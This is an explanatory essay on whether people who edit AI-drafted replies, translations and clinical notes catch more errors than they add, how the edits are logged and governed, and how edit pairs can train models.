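Suppose vigilance does wear away. Whether customers are worse off depends on how much the drafts improve in the meantime. If each draft contains at most one error, then:

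$$\text{share of replies sent with an error} = \text{share of drafts with an error} \times \text{miss rate}$$

If 10% of the shop's drafts contain an error and employees miss 30% of these, 3% of replies go out with an error. If a new model reduces the share of faulty drafts to 1% but the employees relax and miss 60% of them, 0.6% of replies go out with an error. That is a fifth as many as before, even though the employees have become much worse at catching errors.

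In this example, no loss of vigilance could cancel out the improvement. If employees approved every draft unread, 1% of replies would contain an error, down from 3% originally. But a loss of vigilance could cancel out a smaller improvement. If employees missed 60% of faulty drafts, the share of drafts with faults would have to fall below 5% before customers benefited.

Checking less may be a sensible use of the employees' time. They used to correct 70 of every 1,000 drafts. They now correct four, and at their old catch rate they would correct only seven. If the shop can make up for a wrong reply with a short apology, reading 1,000 drafts closely to catch three more errors is probably not worthwhile.

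The falling error rate is therefore reassuring if the errors do little harm, are easy to correct and resemble the ones that employees missed before. The rate also has to fall faster than the number of drafts grows. If the shop sends five times as many replies with the new model, the same number of customers will receive an error as before.

The total is misleading when a few errors are much worse than the rest. Suppose two of the old model's 100 errors per 1,000 drafts were severe, and the new model makes far fewer minor errors but just as many severe ones.

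| Per 1,000 drafts | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors in the drafts | 98 | 8 |
| Severe errors in the drafts | 2 | 2 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 60% |
| Minor errors sent | 29.4 | 4.8 |
| Severe errors sent | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| All errors sent | 30 | 6 |

The total number of errors falls by 80%, but severe errors double. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a severe error is. If it counts as much as 25 minor ones, as a critical error does in the translation framework MQM, the new model is still better, with 34.8 error points instead of 44.4. If it counts as much as 41 or more minor errors, the improvement disappears. A reply that treats a life-threatening illness as a stomach virus is certainly that serious, unlike a wrong refund date.

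A better model may well make fewer severe errors too, but an organisation that tracks only total errors can't tell. At about one severe error per 1,000 replies, it would have to check many thousands of replies to find out.

The drafts may also get worse again. Suppose the shop changes its refund policy and nobody updates the model's instructions, so 10% of drafts contain an error once more. Employees who still miss 60% of errors would let them through in 6% of replies, twice as many as before the new model. They might become more careful once they noticed, but in Beck and colleagues' experiment, three wrong values in a row didn't make people better at catching the errors that followed.

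## Do human edits still improve the drafts of stronger models?

The refund calculations in the previous section assumed that employees correct some errors and never add any. Real editors also add errors. As drafts improve, editors have fewer errors to remove and more correct text to damage, so past some point editing makes the average draft worse.

### The break-even point

Divide the drafts into segments, such as sentences, and count each segment as right or wrong. Let *e* be the share of segments that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *h* the share of correct segments that a harmful edit makes wrong. Then:

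$$\text{net gain} = ec - (1 - e)h$$

The editor repairs a share *ec* of all segments and spoils a share (1 − *e*)*h*. The two cancel out when

$$e = \frac{h}{c + h}$$

If an editor corrects 60% of the wrong segments and spoils 5% of the right ones, editing adds more errors than it removes when fewer than about 7.7% of the segments in the draft are wrong.

| Wrong segments per 1,000 | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong after editing |
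|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 77 | 46 | 46 | 77 |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

When drafts are good, avoiding harmful edits matters more than catching every error. An editor who caught every error but still spoiled 5% of the correct segments would lower the break-even point only to 4.8%. One who still caught 60% of the errors but spoiled just 1% of the correct segments would lower it to 1.6%.

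These rates are invented. Minder and colleagues found that about one in twelve changes made a translation worse, but that is a share of changes, whereas *h* is a share of correct segments. Both rates probably also shift as drafts improve, because the remaining errors may be harder to see and people may change fewer sentences.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Multiplying *h* by *s*, the average severity of an added error divided by that of a removed one, corrects for this. If the editor removes major errors, worth 5 points in MQM, and adds minor ones, worth 1 point, *s* is 0.2 and the break-even point falls from 7.7% to 1.6%. If the editor mostly fixes commas and occasionally makes a correct date wrong, *s* could be 5, and editing would do net harm if fewer than about 29% of segments were wrong.

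### Better models, same grades

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks, such as analysing a test or writing a report. Each person worked with one of 13 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or without AI. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. They also graded the models' own answers to tasks that needed no outside tools.

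| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.52 |
| People with any model | 4.34 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to just over 6 |

The grades of the models' own answers rose by 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model (p < 0.01). The grades of people using the models barely changed (−0.03 points, p ≈ 0.85). People improved on the weaker models' own answers, but their work with the strongest models scored roughly 0.7 to 1.7 points lower than what those models produced alone.

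The flat line is uncertain because it is based on only 167 submissions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.27, so the quality of people's work could have risen about half as fast as the models' own. In a comment on *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali's post about the experiment, one reader estimated that a line through the plotted averages would rise by about 0.3. Merali replied that the regression gives more weight to models with more submissions and adjusts for task difficulty.

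Grades rose with a model's release date, by about 0.4 points a year, but that analysis included people who worked without AI, so it partly measures the benefit of having any model at all.

### Why would people make a good answer worse?

Merali writes in a post that the mechanism is unknown and that the experiment wasn't designed to find it. The paper suggests that people satisfice, or stop once the work seems good enough. This fits the time they saved, about 8% for each year of model progress. But submitting a strong model's answer unchanged was the easiest option, and it would probably have earned a grade of 5 or more, which brought a $15 bonus that doubled the pay. Satisficing is a better explanation if people took a shortcut earlier, for instance by asking the model a quick question instead of giving it the whole task.

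The chat interface made such shortcuts possible. Each model working alone received the full task, while participants chose what to paste into a text-only chat window. Someone who left out half of the instructions would have had a worse draft to edit. A low grade could therefore come from poor prompting or harmful editing, so the grades don't cleanly measure post-editing. Comparing the chat logs with the submissions would help distinguish the two.

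People may also have edited the answers towards what they would have written themselves. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed 869 keystroke logs of people revising computer science abstracts. Edits improved the weakest passages most and made the strongest ones worse, according to automatic measures of qualities such as coherence. Some of this could be chance, since a passage with an unusually high score tends to score lower after any change. AI editing had a similar effect. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 edited the abstracts, they raised the weaker half to about average but made the stronger half less coherent.

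Other results from the same experiment suggest that people make fewer changes to fluent AI text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors who didn't know the source of an abstract changed about 63 fewer characters when an AI had written it. They also edited less when they found the text readable.

Misjudging the AI could matter too. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model in which people who overrate an AI cut their own effort too far, so a stronger AI can lead to worse results. People who underrate it still benefit from a stronger AI, but more slowly. Overrating is an unlikely explanation for Merali's result, because people who fully trusted a strong AI would have submitted its answer unchanged. Underrating is more plausible, since someone who doesn't recognise an excellent answer has a reason to change it.

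The participants may not have been good enough to judge the best answers. Merali recruited most of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Screening excluded about 90% of applicants, and 79% of those who remained had at least three years' experience. But they averaged only half marks without AI, so more skilled professionals might have preserved or improved the strongest answers.

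### Translators did benefit from better models

Online recruitment can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier experiment with online recruits had a different result. Merali (2024), in a paper with the same main title, hired 300 professional translators through freelance websites to translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Their grades rose by 0.25 points out of 7 and they worked 12.3% faster with each tenfold increase in the training compute of the model they used.

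A translator can give the model the whole task by pasting in the text, which leaves less room for poor prompting. The translators had also passed a translation test and rated their skill with AI tools higher than the later participants did (4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.56). The difference between the experiments' results could also be due to chance, because 0.25 is just inside the confidence interval for the later experiment.

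Merali compared translators who had different models. Better models would have led to better grades even if everyone had submitted the machine's translation unread, so the rising grades don't show that the translators improved the drafts.

### Edits to strong drafts in other studies

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When people were better than the AI, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

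A Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), came closer to ordinary post-editing. An AI system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios and drafted a medical note and a message to the patient. Experienced physicians then edited the drafts. Independent raters judged that the edits improved the diagnoses in four scenarios and made them worse in 13. When other clinicians did the interviews and wrote the drafts, the physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in 17% to 20% of scenarios. The clinicians' drafts had less accurate diagnoses, so there was more to fix.

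Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured both terms of the net-gain formula in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, although their participants answered questions instead of editing drafts. The 3,957 questions included whether an AI agent's plan was safe, and the researchers used the most common answer from three people as the human answer. Claude Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of the questions. People working without AI were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. Replacing all of Sonnet's answers with the human ones would therefore have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

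People who saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on 21% of the questions it got wrong, down from 37% without help. They were wrong on about 16% of the questions it got right, down from 24% without help. With *c* at 0.21 and *h* at 0.16, the break-even error rate is about 44%. Sonnet's error rate was lower, so using people's answers would again have reduced accuracy. When Gemini instead helped by splitting the task into smaller questions, the resulting answers were about one point more accurate than Gemini's own.

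### Human and machine editors

A second model could do the editing instead of a person. In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared professional post-editors with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which first looked for errors and then corrected them. The table shows error points per segment for translations into German, so lower is better.

| Draft | Unedited | Edited by people | Edited by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 3.79 | 3.53 | 2.76 |
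| GPT-4 | 3.30 | 2.98 | 3.36 |
| Mid-ranked system | 6.45 | 3.83 | 4.02 |

Human editors helped more with machine drafts and Gemini with human translations, where it reduced major errors by 28%, compared with 3% for human editors. Gemini increased major errors in GPT-4's drafts by 8.5%. A second round of human editing didn't improve the human translations further. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

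In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) had newer models edit human translations into 54 languages. Human editors tended to revise literal wording, while the models left it in place and revised idiomatic wording instead. On an automatic error scale from 0 to 25, the unedited translations scored 3.0. The strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, lowered this to 2.8, but two versions of Olmo 3 raised it above 5. The study doesn't establish which errors each kind of editor catches, and there seems to be no recent error count comparable to Liu and colleagues'.

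People and models still make different mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, if the right answer were always chosen whenever either of two sources had it, accuracy would be 78% to 79% for a person paired with a model, but 75% for Sonnet paired with Gemini.

The difficulty is knowing which source to believe. Shi and colleagues tested 260 ways of combining the answers, which on average scored 0.3 points below the better source alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the gain over AI alone was only 0.4 points, partly because the model's confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. An organisation therefore can't yet rely on a model's confidence to decide which drafts a person should edit.

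### Reasons to keep a human editor anyway

An editor may know something the model doesn't. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, some by editing AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted them to local practice and patients' expectations. Merali's comparison with AI-only answers couldn't capture this advantage, because the task included all the information needed.

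Theory supports the same point. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the less information a person and an AI have in common, the wider the range of AI ability over which the two together outperform either alone. The person's information can still be wrong, and *Actionable Feedback* (2026) warns that clinicians' edits may add errors or unsupported claims. The person's advantage also shrinks once the organisation gives the model the same information. For example, if the shop tells staff about a refund delay, they will correct every draft until someone adds the delay to the model's instructions.

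Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. In Vedadi and colleagues' study, the physician authorised each message and remained responsible for the decision, as medical regulation generally requires. But the physician only has to approve a draft to be accountable for it. A physician who corrects only clear errors is just as accountable as one who rewrites half the draft, and probably makes fewer harmful edits.

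Rare severe errors can justify editing even when it increases the total number of errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 short replies contain an error, and one of these is severe. An editor who catches 60% of errors removes on average 5.4 minor errors and 0.6 severe ones. If the editor also introduces a minor error into 5% of the correct replies, that adds about 50 minor errors. Editing is worthwhile only if a severe error is at least as bad as about 74 minor ones.

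Missing a life-threatening illness is that bad. But if editors caught only a third of the severe errors, as the physicians did in Biro and colleagues' simulation, the threshold would rise to about 132 minor errors.

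## Are the edits recorded, and what can the record show?

An organisation needs at least the drafts and the final texts to find out whether its editors do more good than harm. Many companies keep both, even though the editor sees one version replace the other. Alibaba could count the suggestions its agents edited before sending, and the scribe vendor in the Davis pilot could compare its drafts with the finished notes word by word. Arrangements differ in who holds both versions, whether anyone explains the edits and who may train a model on them.

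### Who holds the edit pair?

| Setting | Does the draft survive? | Is there a reason with the edit? | Who decides whether a developer may train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Sometimes, on the agency's or client's platform | Seldom | The client, the agency and the platform, by contract |
| Customer service | If the help-desk software logs suggestions | Seldom | The company that employs the agents, by contract with its supplier |
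| Clinical notes | Often, in the health record's audit trail or with the scribe vendor | Seldom | The health system and the vendor, within privacy law |
| Code | In version history after a commit; before that, only in the assistant's logs | Sometimes, in review comments and prompts | The user on some individual plans, the employer on business plans |

Most professional translators work with a translation memory, a database that pairs each source sentence with its approved translation and offers that translation when a similar sentence comes up. The memory normally doesn't contain the machine's draft, so nobody can tell from it whether the machine or the translator chose a word. But the platform may store the draft separately. Some agencies need both the draft and the final translation because they set the fee after the work, based on the edit distance between the two.

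Health records provide the best evidence that edits are preserved on a large scale. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, took 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections from audit trails at the University of California, Irvine. The notes came from 241 clinicians who used the AI scribe Abridge between December 2023 and April 2025.

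The researchers wanted to know whether clinicians replace lay terms with medical ones. They sometimes did, for example changing "high blood pressure" to "hypertension", but these direct swaps made up only about 1.2% of the lay terms they deleted. Lay terms became 28% less frequent and medical terms 29%, so clinicians were mostly condensing the drafts.

The same record shows large differences between clinicians. Of the 207 with enough notes to compare, 28 cut far more than the rest, and four left the number of lay and medical terms unchanged in every section. As with the untouched notes at Davis, the audit trail doesn't show why the clinicians edited as they did.

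A developer can also use edit pairs to find problems that recur across its drafts. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), when clinicians replaced a passage, they added words of uncertainty more often than they removed them. The pattern differed between scribe vendors, although the comparison didn't adjust for differences between the vendors' patients. A vendor might conclude from such edits that its drafts sound too certain.

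An audit trail doesn't show whether a clinician deleted a sentence because it was false or because of its style or format, so researchers had to ask clinicians why they made their edits. Those interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* said they removed informal wording and repetition, and one found the drafts "too wordy and paragraphy". They also rearranged text that didn't fit the format of their record system.

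Even an edit pair with a reason is of limited use without the information the drafting model had. *Actionable Feedback* used a language model to label clinicians' edits to hospital discharge summaries. The labelling model received both versions and all the patient's notes from before the discharge, because without the notes it couldn't have checked whether an edit added something they didn't support. The shop would likewise have to save the refund policy that applied that day.

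According to *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, a page from the US law firm Epstein Becker Green, AI tools in hospitals also generate transcripts, prompts, confidence scores and alternative recommendations. Health systems have to decide which of these belong in the legal medical record. A hospital might reasonably worry that a saved draft with a serious error could later turn up in a lawsuit, even if a physician corrected it within a minute.

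### Who may train on the edits?

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, published unusually clear terms in 2026 on training with user data. Since 24 April, it may train its models on data from people who use its coding assistant Copilot on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opt out. The data include "outputs accepted or modified by you", the surrounding code, comments, file names and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. A programmer who accepts a refund function from Copilot and changes a 30 in it to 14 may therefore be supplying training data before committing the code.

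The policy excludes the Business and Enterprise plans and any enterprise-owned repository. It also excludes stored code in private repositories, but not the code that Copilot processes while someone works in one. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft and other companies in the same group, but not with outside model developers. GitHub had already trained on interaction data from Microsoft employees, and it reports that programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions, though this doesn't show that the suggestions contained fewer errors.

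Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), users keep ownership of what they type and of Copilot's output, but those who don't opt out give GitHub and its affiliates a licence to train on both. In the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. If a user opts out later, GitHub stops collecting their data from that point. The user can also request deletion of their data, but the announcement doesn't mention removing its influence from models already trained on it.

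Some translation services make a similar distinction between individual and business customers. As of 2025, DeepL's privacy policy allowed it to train on text entered in its free translator and on users' corrections, but the company promised paying Pro customers that it would not train on theirs. A translator who pasted a client's contract into the free version could therefore have given DeepL both the contract and the corrections to train on.

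Customer service is different because the employee usually has no setting to change. The shop signs the contract with the help-desk supplier, and the shop's replies contain customers' personal data. Under EU data protection law, a supplier that processes such data on the shop's behalf may use it only on the shop's instructions. The supplier therefore can't train a general model on employees' corrections just because the employees haven't objected. But if the shop agrees to the training, an employee who objects may have no way to opt out.

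### Why do editors rarely report what they fix?

Software can automatically save the AI draft and the edited version, but the reason for an edit usually has to come from the editor, who gains little by giving it. Translators often earn a fixed rate per word, so they aren't paid for time spent explaining a mistranslated term, and customer service agents have the next chat waiting.

Many editors also have nobody to report corrections to. A freelance translator may not know which company's model produced the draft, and the agency may have no way to pass corrections on. Even when a channel exists, confidentiality can prevent editors from using it, because the most useful report would include the source sentence, which may come from an unpublished contract or a patient's record.

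People can also get into the habit of fixing the problem in front of them. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School described this habit in "Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures" (2003) after observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. When supplies or information were missing, nurses typically found a way to get what they needed and went back to their patients. They rarely told anyone who could have removed the cause, so the same problem came back on later shifts.

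Tucker and Edmondson explained the nurses' behavior partly by their working conditions. The nurses had little spare time, and their hospitals valued people who solved problems without bothering others. An employee who corrects the same refund date 40 times a month is in a similar position. The employee looks reliable, and the manager has no reason to suspect the drafts are faulty until a colleague who doesn't know the policy starts sending them uncorrected.

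### Do editors have a claim to their edits?

Editors may also have reason to keep quiet because, if their corrections improve the model, the employer may need fewer of them or pay them less. Whether they should share in the benefit is an old question in translation. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that machine translation depends on the work of many human translators and that people should receive small payments when others profit from their data.

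Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond raised the same question about the technical support agents in their study. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked well, so it spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. The best agents had contributed the most valuable examples but gained almost nothing.

In medicine, the complaint is more about workload and responsibility. RACmonitor's *AI in Healthcare Documentation* describes correcting AI text as a "second job" and points out that the clinician who signed a note is liable if it is wrong. Meanwhile, the vendor may get a better model from the corrections.

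The argument for paying editors extra is strongest when they do more than their ordinary task, such as labelling errors or explaining their changes. An employer can reply that it already pays for the edits as part of the job. This reply is less convincing for a freelancer whose fee was based on the client using the translation once.

Fair payment would also be hard to calculate. An agency that pays by edit distance pays far more for rewriting a paragraph than for correcting a number from 30 to 14, and almost nothing for a careful check that finds no errors. If it paid for training value instead, someone would have to estimate how much a single edit contributes to a model trained on millions of edits.

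Giving people control over how their edits are used may be more practical than paying them for the edits. Copilot's individual users can refuse to share theirs, but translators, clinicians and agents mostly depend on what their clients and employers negotiate.

### What 33 fixes can mean

Suppose the shop saves every edit pair, and 100 of 1,000 drafted replies each contain one error. Employees miss two thirds of the errors, the rate in Biro and colleagues' simulation, and make no other changes. The log would then contain 33 corrected drafts, which suggests an error rate of 3.3% when the true rate is 10%. A manager who counted the 967 untouched drafts as correct would overlook the 67 (6.9%) that contain an error.

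The same log could result from very different situations:

| Flawed drafts per 1,000 | Catch rate | Fixes in the log | Flawed replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 100% | 33 | 0 |
| 66 | 50% | 33 | 33 |
| 100 | 33% | 33 | 67 |
| 330 | 10% | 33 | 297 |

The shop could calculate the number of flawed drafts by dividing the number of fixes by the catch rate, but the log doesn't contain the catch rate. This also makes changes over time hard to interpret. If fixes fall from 33 a month to 17, either the drafts have about half as many errors or the employees are catching about half as large a share of them. Customers are much worse off in the second case.

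Style edits push the apparent error rate in the other direction. If employees also restyle a fifth of all drafts, whether or not these contain an error, the log shows about 226 edited drafts, an apparent error rate of 22.6%. About 13 of the 67 missed errors are in those edited drafts and look as if someone has dealt with them. If employees restyle only 7% of drafts, the log shows about 101 edited drafts, which happens to be almost exactly the true number of flawed drafts, even though two thirds of the errors still reach customers.

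Timing data can help a little. An employee who sends a 120-word reply two seconds after it appears can't have read it, but one who takes two minutes may have been checking the policy or answering another customer.

The shop can learn more by having a second person recheck a random sample of untouched replies against the policy and the order records. In a sample of 200 of the 967, it should expect about 14 with an error. That suggests about 67 in all, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41 to 110. This works only if the second person finds errors that the first one missed.

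### Estimating errors with two editors

The shop can also estimate how many errors nobody has found by giving the same drafts to two editors who don't see each other's corrections. Suppose each editor finds 30 errors, and 20 of these are the same.

The second editor found 20 of the first editor's 30 errors, which suggests a catch rate of two thirds. If the second editor's 30 errors are two thirds of the total, there are about 45:

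$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{30 \times 30}{20} = 45$$

Together the editors found 40 different errors, so about five remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. Because the numbers here are small, the true total could be anywhere from 40 to about 51, allowing only for chance.

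A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the editors' misses are unrelated and all errors are equally easy to catch. In Sarti and colleagues' study, for example, the translators without highlights missed nearly every wrong acronym. Suppose the drafts contain 45 errors that each editor catches two thirds of the time and 55 that neither notices. Each editor would still find 30 errors, with 20 found by both, and the estimate would still be 45, although the true number is 100.

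The estimate can also be too high. If one editor concentrates on numbers and the other on names, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly all of them. The count also has to leave out stylistic edits, because two people will restyle different sentences and the small overlap will look like a large number of undiscovered errors.

For drafts that sound plausible, the estimate is probably a minimum. The shop could still learn more from it than from its ordinary log, in which each draft has only one editor. Having two people edit the same 100 drafts each month would take little work compared with having two people edit every draft.

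### Proposals to monitor edits in health records

In medicine, several groups have proposed monitoring edits as a routine safety measure. Taylor, for example, recommends watching both untouched and heavily edited notes. Bala (2026), an analyst at a medical billing company, suggests in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* that medical practices track how many notes go out unedited and treat it as a warning sign when a physician stops editing altogether.

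This is a sensible prompt to look more closely. It would probably fail as a target for individual physicians, because they could turn an untouched note into an edited one by deleting a single word. It would also penalise physicians who read carefully and happen to receive good drafts.

The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, suggests a measure of length. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* calculates it as

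$$\text{length change} = \frac{\text{words in AI note} - \text{words in physician's note}}{\text{words in physician's note}}$$

If an AI note has 500 words and the physician's note has 400, the difference in length is 25%. CHAI sets no pass mark and tells organisations to use either clinician-written or finalised notes as their own baseline. If the baseline is the finalised version of the same notes, the difference falls to zero when physicians stop editing, which looks like a perfect result. Using notes that clinicians wrote without AI as the baseline avoids this problem.

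Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco are developing a broader system called IMPACC. Their *Overview of Approach* describes how they reviewed the literature and used a consensus process to choose a first set of measures for AI scribes, focusing on safety, equity and workflow. Slides on the National Academies website list automation bias and loss of skill among what IMPACC should track. In one example, a patient had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and the decision was to stop it. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus," an error whose correction would add very little to the edit distance.

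Few organisations have tested such monitoring in practice. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) notes that there are many published governance frameworks but few working examples. One plan for monitoring an AI scribe covered 8,527 patient encounters and measured documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

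Other proposals would mark which words came from the AI. In *Tracing the Pen*, Nargesi and colleagues (2026) review ways to distinguish AI-written from human-written text in health records. *The charting front just got louder* (2026), a summary of their article, lists notices to readers, watermarks, and tags that the software vendor adds, much as some record systems flag copied text. Programs that try to detect AI text afterwards are less dependable, particularly once someone has edited the text.

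Tagging text by its source is technically feasible. The National Academy of Medicine's *Characterizing the source of text in electronic health record progress notes* describes an earlier UCSF study of 23,630 hospital notes, in which software distinguished typed, copied and imported text character by character. HL7, a health data standards organisation, is drafting a common format for AI-generated data. An example in its *Provenance AI generated patient resource* records when the event happened, which policy applied and which people or systems took part.

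With tags, the next doctor could see that the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus" and that nobody changed it, but not whether a colleague had checked it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which concerns health information for the public, makes the related point that an AI label alone provides little evidence about accuracy. In addition to a label, it proposes preserving important revisions, withdrawn claims and the reasons for each change, which would be the fourth degree of recording.

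### What does EU law require?

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight and logging apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. The systems must also log events automatically. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not specifically require these organisations to save edit pairs.

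FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists employment screening, credit scoring and education among the high-risk uses. A tool that drafts assessments of job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that drafts refund replies or ordinary translations probably would not. An AI scribe could also count if it is part of a medical device that needs outside certification.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

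The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. They require developers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to its output, although systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026. Organisations that publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it. They are exempt if the text has had either human review or editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

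In its guidelines on these rules, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as people with relevant knowledge deliberately examining the substance and, at a minimum, checking the facts. Correcting spelling and grammar, cursory approval, and review by another AI system are not enough. If an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. An AI translation of a human-written article qualifies if a person has reviewed the translation.

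Most of the messages discussed so far fall outside this rule. The Commission doesn't regard a text as published if it is private correspondence, even for professional purposes, or if it circulates only within an organisation. A refund reply or a message to a patient therefore needs no label under this rule, even if no one has reviewed it. A storm warning on a weather service's social media page does need one unless someone has reviewed it.

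The Commission's definition concerns what the reviewer examined, which a log of edits can't establish. A reviewer who checks the storm warning's wind speeds and affected areas against the forecast and finds nothing to change has met the standard, but leaves an empty edit. Correcting only three commas produces an edit pair without meeting the standard. A weather service that wants to rely on the exception would do better to record who made the check and which forecast they used.

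## How can an edit be used to train a model?

A developer who has edit pairs and permission to train on them still has to decide what the model should learn from each one. For the refund reply, the record contains the context *x* (the customer's question and the order record), the draft *y*, which gives 30 days, and the edited text *y*′, which gives 14. Misra and colleagues distinguish three ways to use such a record. The developer can train the model to imitate *y*′, train it to prefer *y*′ to *y*, or treat the distance between the two as a penalty.

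All three methods change the probabilities that a language model gives to possible responses. The model computes the probability of a response, written π(*y* | *x*), by multiplying the probabilities of the words in it, each given the words before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the records.

### Imitating the edited text

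In supervised fine-tuning, the developer makes the edited texts more probable. With *n* records, numbered by *i*, the loss is

$$L_{\text{imitate}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

If the model gives the corrected refund reply a probability of 0.2, that record contributes a loss of 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69. The draft doesn't appear in the formula, so the model gets no direct information that 30 was wrong.

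Training a model to imitate post-edits can also make the faulty drafts more likely. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, trained a translation model on post-edits of other systems' drafts. The drafts that editors had changed were not in the training data, but they became more probable along with the post-edits, presumably because a draft and its post-edit share most of their words. In Russian, the probability of the drafts rose more than that of the post-edits. But the model could barely translate into Russian before this training, so almost any sensible training would have made both more probable.

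Partial edits are another problem. If the employee corrects the date but overlooks a wrong payment method in the next sentence, the model learns to imitate that error too. Misra and colleagues' analysis uses γ, the lowest probability that a user turns a draft into the best response, whatever the draft. They prove, under assumptions about how users edit, that

$$\text{distance of edited texts from ideal} \le (1-\gamma) \times \text{distance of drafts from ideal}$$

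The distance measures how much the probabilities of possible responses differ between two sources of text. If γ is 0.2, up to 80% of the original distance can remain after editing, and collecting more edits of the same drafts doesn't reduce it. The developer could instead retrain the model, collect edits of its new drafts and repeat. After five rounds, at most about a third of the original distance would remain, apart from errors due to limited data.

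### Preferring the edit to the draft

An incomplete correction can still be better than the draft, and preference training uses only that comparison. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. For one edit pair, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_0(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)$$

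Here π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model made before this training. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable a text has become during training. β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The developer averages the loss over all pairs.

Suppose training is already under way and β is 0.1. The logarithm of the first fraction is +2, so the corrected refund reply is about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model. The logarithm of the second is −3, so the draft is about a twentieth as probable as before. The calculation is then:

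$$\text{margin} = 0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5$$

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(0.5) = -\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$$

Before training, both logarithms were 0 and the loss was 0.69. The next update raises the probability of the 14-day reply and lowers that of the 30-day reply. This update is about a quarter weaker than at the start, because DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

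The words before the first change have the same probability in both texts, so they cancel out. For the refund reply, this leaves "14" against "30" and the words after them. The update therefore concentrates on the correction, whereas imitation also trains the model on the unchanged opening. If the editor changes nothing, everything cancels and the model learns nothing.

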